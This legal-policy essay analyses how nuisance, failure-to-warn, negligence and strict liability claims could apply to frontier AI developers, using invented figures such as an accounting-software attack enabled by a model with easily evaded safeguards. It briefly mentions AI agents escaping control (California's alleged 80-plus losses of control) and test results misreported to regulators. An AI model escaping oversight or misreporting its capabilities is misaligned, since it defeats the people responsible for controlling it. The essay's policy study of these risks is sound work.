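All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer hosts a model whose safeguards it knows are easy to evade. A criminal uses the model to exploit a flaw in popular accounting software and breaks into several hundred companies. In response, 200,000 organisations that use the software each spend $3,000 on emergency defence, for a total of $600 million.

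Hardly any of the 200,000 organisations would sue alone. Each would need the developer's records, an expert on AI safeguards and a legal team. If that cost $1 million, an organisation would spend more than 300 times what it could recover. A class action could spread the cost, but the economic loss rule might defeat it, because most of the organisations spent money without suffering any damage. A judge might also refuse to let them sue as a group over a missing warning if each had to prove how it would have responded to one. Public nuisance claims would be difficult too, because an expense shared by so many organisations is hardly a special injury.

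A warning could have helped some of them. Suppose the developer had found the flaw two months before the attack and told the software's maker, who could then have offered a routine update that cost each customer $500 to install. If 40% of the organisations had installed it in time, those 80,000 would have saved $2,500 each, or $200 million in total. The other 120,000 would still have spent $360 million on emergency defence. If the developer had known only that its model was good at hacking, it could have published only a general caution, which would have saved almost nothing.

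A state could sue for public nuisance on behalf of all 200,000 without showing how any of them would have responded to a warning. But in California it could not recover their $600 million, because the lead paint decision does not allow an abatement fund to reimburse past spending. The order could cover only the remaining hazard. Suppose 60,000 small organisations have bought monitoring tools but still run the flawed software, and fixing it would cost $1,500 each. The fund would need $90 million for the repairs and perhaps $10 million for a team to carry them out. The judge could also order the developer to strengthen its safeguards and watch for similar attacks.

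The state would still have to persuade the judge that 200,000 separate bills amount to interference with a public right. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court rejected a similar argument in school districts' suits against social media companies. According to the think tank AEI, she held that none of the four states whose law she applied treats individual injuries to health as a public nuisance, even collectively. The state would have a better case if the attack had also shut down a hospital network or a payment system that everyone in a city relied on.

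### A catastrophe that has not happened

If a dangerous model has not yet hurt anyone, nobody has a failure-to-warn claim. A government may still be able to sue for *anticipatory nuisance*, which allows a court to restrict or forbid conduct that threatens to cause a nuisance.

Courts have long had this power. In the 1910 case *Nelson v. Swedish Evangelical Lutheran Cemetery Ass'n*, reproduced by Hall Approved, Minnesota's Supreme Court said that people threatened by a nuisance could ask for an injunction instead of relying only on damages. It quoted an 1887 US Supreme Court opinion on the power of courts to prevent threatened nuisances before they do irreparable harm. The Minnesota court added that whether a cemetery is a nuisance depends on the circumstances. By the same reasoning, a state would need evidence about a particular developer's models and precautions, not just about the dangers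 of AI in general.

Courts usually set a high standard for such orders. Many require a high probability of harm, or even reasonable certainty, and they are reluctant to act against a danger far in the future. The best-known modern example is *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 1981. The village sued to close a hazardous waste site, and the county, the local farm bureau and the state's attorney general brought similar claims. According to PastPaperHero's *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Servs., Inc*, the trial included extensive expert evidence about whether the ground would subside, whether the waste would escape, and whether the chemicals would react with each other.

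The court upheld an order closing the site. According to LexPlug's *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services, Inc*, it held that a court can act on a high probability of future harm without waiting for an environmental catastrophe. The operator's state permits did not protect it, because the state had relied on inaccurate data to issue them. A regulator's approval could likewise fail to protect an AI developer that obtained it with misleading test results.

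Justice Ryan agreed with the result but wanted a more flexible test, under which the more severe the harm, the less likely it has to be. The difference matters a great deal for frontier AI. An 80% chance of an accident that does $10 million in damage has an expected loss of $8 million, while a 1% chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion in damage has an expected loss of $10 billion (these figures are also invented). A court that insists on a high probability could prevent only the $10 million accident.

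Ryan's test makes more sense for catastrophes, because requiring a high probability of harm would let a company take a one-in-five chance of destroying a town. But the test depends on a probability that nobody can yet estimate well for AI. Engineers can study the soil under a waste site, whereas no comparable method shows how likely a particular model is to help a terrorist kill thousands of people. If the imagined harm is large enough, even a tiny, largely invented probability would justify stopping almost any research. A court using Ryan's test should therefore first require solid evidence that the defendant's own conduct creates the danger.

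Some of that evidence now exists. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one model had reached that point. Still, a capable model does not make an attack probable, because an attacker would also need materials and a way past the safeguards. The evidence about escaping agents is better suited to an anticipatory claim. California alleges more than 80 losses of control, and a court can examine how each happened and how much worse it could have been. The danger is also close in time, because developers are running more tests now.

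For the worst harms, a nuisance suit is useful only before they happen, when they are hardest to prove. If a state waits for stronger evidence, an order may come too late, because a judge cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied or a virus that is already spreading. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that nobody could sue over human extinction.

### Harms larger than any company's assets

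The Noema essay also considers a less extreme disaster in which an AI system kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. A company cannot lose more than it has, so liability would deter it less.

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that has $5 billion in assets, could cause a $200 billion catastrophe, and can choose from three safety programmes. The table uses his figures for the programmes' costs and risks, and multiplies each risk by the amount the developer or society could lose. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

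| Safety programme | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Developer's expected loss | Developer's total | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 50 | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 25 | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 5 | 205 | 400 |

Under strict liability, the developer would pay for a catastrophe however careful it had been, so it would choose the basic programme, which has the lowest total cost to the developer. Society would be far better off with the comprehensive programme. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the developer more reason to be careful, because a careful company may owe nothing.

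His own figures only partly support this. If courts accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, it would cost the developer $50 million with no expected liability, compared with a total of $60 million for the basic one. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy.

A court order avoids this problem. A company with $5 billion cannot pay for a $200 billion catastrophe, but it can afford a $200 million safety programme, and a judge who found an anticipatory nuisance could order it to adopt one. This is probably the best economic argument for nuisance over claims that can lead only to damages. But the judge would have to know which programme is adequate, and an expert regulator could impose the same requirement with less guesswork.

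Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes another proposed response, "shared residual liability", under which frontier AI companies would be jointly liable for catastrophic damages that the responsible company could not pay. Its model is the state associations that cover failed insurers' obligations. The plan would give companies a strong reason to object to a competitor's reckless testing. But careful companies would have to pay for others' carelessness, and even the companies' combined assets might not cover the damages.

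### Negligence and strict liability as rivals

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because many of the benefits of frontier AI go to people other than the developer. In his example, a medical chatbot suggests a plausible but mistaken diagnosis, and the patient dies. If the developer had to pay for every such mistake, however careful it had been, it might stop offering medical help that saves many other patients.

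Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, would address this problem by subsidising beneficial AI. Ramakrishnan replies that even a heavily subsidised developer would make its model refuse any useful request that might lead to a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan has the better argument, since a subsidy would solve the problem only if it rewarded particular answers in particular circumstances.

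Weil argues for strict liability because negligence requires a court to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. In a passage quoted by Ramakrishnan, Weil says that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", so a court could not identify one. The Noema essay similarly compares building frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping wild animals, activities for which people must pay for the resulting harm even if they were careful. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposals, Weil also calls for wider use of punitive damages.

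Ramakrishnan answers that releasing an unpredictable model can itself be negligent. In 2014 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too dangerous for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, which would sound more like an admission of recklessness than a defence.

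He acknowledges that proving negligence can be expensive, especially because many of the best experts have worked for the leading AI companies or depend on them for access to models. He therefore proposes a *behavioural malfunction* rule. If a model did something clearly wrong, such as encouraging a child's suicide, a jury could infer from this alone that the developer was negligent.

Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers a model bill that limits strict liability for frontier developers to catastrophes. This limit would protect most everyday uses of AI. But developers are least able to pay for catastrophes, so liability would deter least for the harms the bill covers.

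Weil tries to solve that problem by penalizing near misses. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, he proposes that when an AI system causes a fairly small harm that could easily have been much worse, the developer should pay punitive damages that reflect the larger danger. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had money. The Hugging Face attack is a good example, because Porcaro describes the stolen data, which were answers to a test of hacking ability, as fairly benign.

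This proposal and anticipatory nuisance both address a catastrophe before it happens, and both require a court to estimate its likelihood. But a court can award punitive damages only after a plaintiff has been injured, and the developer may pay them without changing how it tests its models.

Negligence and strict liability are usually better than nuisance at compensating victims, but a nuisance claim can let a government stop dangerous testing before anyone has been hurt, which neither of them can do. A duty to warn is narrower than all three, since it requires the developer to disclose a danger but not to reduce it.

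### Orders from fifty states

The main advantage of nuisance is the court order, but this becomes a problem when several states want different orders. In an article, the law firm Hunton stresses that a state's power over nuisances traditionally ends at its borders. A frontier model is hard to divide along those borders. One state might order a developer to keep all conversations for a year so that police can trace attacks, while another orders it to delete them after 30 days to protect privacy. The developer might be able to treat users in the two states differently, but it could not train a new model one way for Florida and another way for California.

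Money judgments conflict less directly because a company can pay different amounts in different states. They can still add up to more than the company has, and the RAND primer warns that a large AI accident could lead to costly suits in many states with different liability rules. The problem is smaller when a developer's home state sues over tests conducted there, as California has done.

Nuisance law's vague standards are also harder to follow in a field that changes so quickly. A safeguard that was reasonable in January may be inadequate by June. The RAND primer's discussion of negligence suggests a partial solution. Courts give considerable weight to industry practice, so careful developers can help set the standard by publishing their safety procedures and adopting them through industry bodies. A nuisance court could use the same evidence to decide what was unreasonable. However, every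 company in the industry may be taking too few precautions.

### Who benefits from silence

AI developers publish far more about the dangers of their products than the lead paint companies did, including test results, risk reports and accounts of accidents. If liability for nuisance depends on knowledge, these publications can be used as evidence against them. A developer that never tested whether its model could help make a biological weapon could more easily say that it didn't know about the danger.

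Ramakrishnan thinks tort law generally creates this incentive. A company that investigates a danger may produce evidence that its product caused harm, and knowing about the danger can expose the company to punitive damages. He finds this especially worrying for AI because the companies have so much of the expertise and the public relies on them to discover the risks.

A duty to warn encourages more openness, because California's strict liability rule does not excuse ignorance and an adequate warning fulfils the duty. But a developer could publish an alarming report, change nothing, and argue that it had told everyone. It might also publish so many vague warnings that readers ignore the few that matter.

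Nuisance law is less of a threat if courts apply the lead paint rule carefully, because the rule requires a company to have promoted the dangerous use, not just known of the danger. A developer that finds a serious risk, reports it and delays the release should face little legal risk from its own report. When a nuisance claim is based on negligence, ignorance also protects a developer less, because failing to run an obvious test can itself be negligent. But a developer that intends to release its model whatever the tests show would still be legally safer without the results.

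Reporting laws can make silence less attractive. Ramakrishnan notes that California and New York now require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks and report certain incidents. In the European Union, the general duty to report serious incidents might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, because Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure and "property" in the rules appears to mean physical objects. The European Commission has tried to work around this possible gap in its guidelines on AI models.

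Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could also increase the damages a developer owes for an injury if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. They could do the same if it had not hired independent investigators, and could make its directors personally liable after a catastrophe. Developers would then pay more for staying ignorant, but he doubts that these measures would fully cancel the incentive to avoid bad news. He wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work before anyone is hurt, though in 2024 he thought such regulation might be premature.

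Legislatures could also keep mandatory incident reports out of damages suits. US law already does this for the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports. Plaintiffs could still prove the facts with other evidence, but a developer would have less reason to omit those facts from its report.

### Using the two claims together

A court could give developers some of the benefits of warning law within a nuisance case. If a developer promptly gave useful details of a danger to the people who could reduce it, the judge could count this as evidence that the developer had behaved reasonably. A late or incomplete disclosure would count for less. This would reward openness without letting a developer excuse a dangerous test merely by announcing it.

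An abatement order can also require warnings, as New Mexico's order against Meta did. A judge could order an AI developer to notify the owners of affected computers within 24 hours of discovering that an agent had escaped. The order would also have to require monitoring good enough to detect an escape.

Governments should keep the two claims separate. A state that bases its nuisance claim mainly on missing warnings invites the objection that succeeded in Oklahoma. It would do better to base that claim on unsafe testing or inadequate safeguards, and leave failure to warn to a separate claim for people a warning could have helped, such as the parents of a depressed teenager.

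In the accounting software example, the state's nuisance suit could raise the $100 million needed to fix the still-vulnerable systems. If a court recognised a duty to tell the software's maker about the flaw, the organisations that would have installed an early update could also seek the $200 million that a warning would have saved them. The sums would not overlap, because the first pays for future repairs and the second for past losses. Even if both suits succeeded completely, the 200,000 organisations would still bear $400 million of what they had spent.
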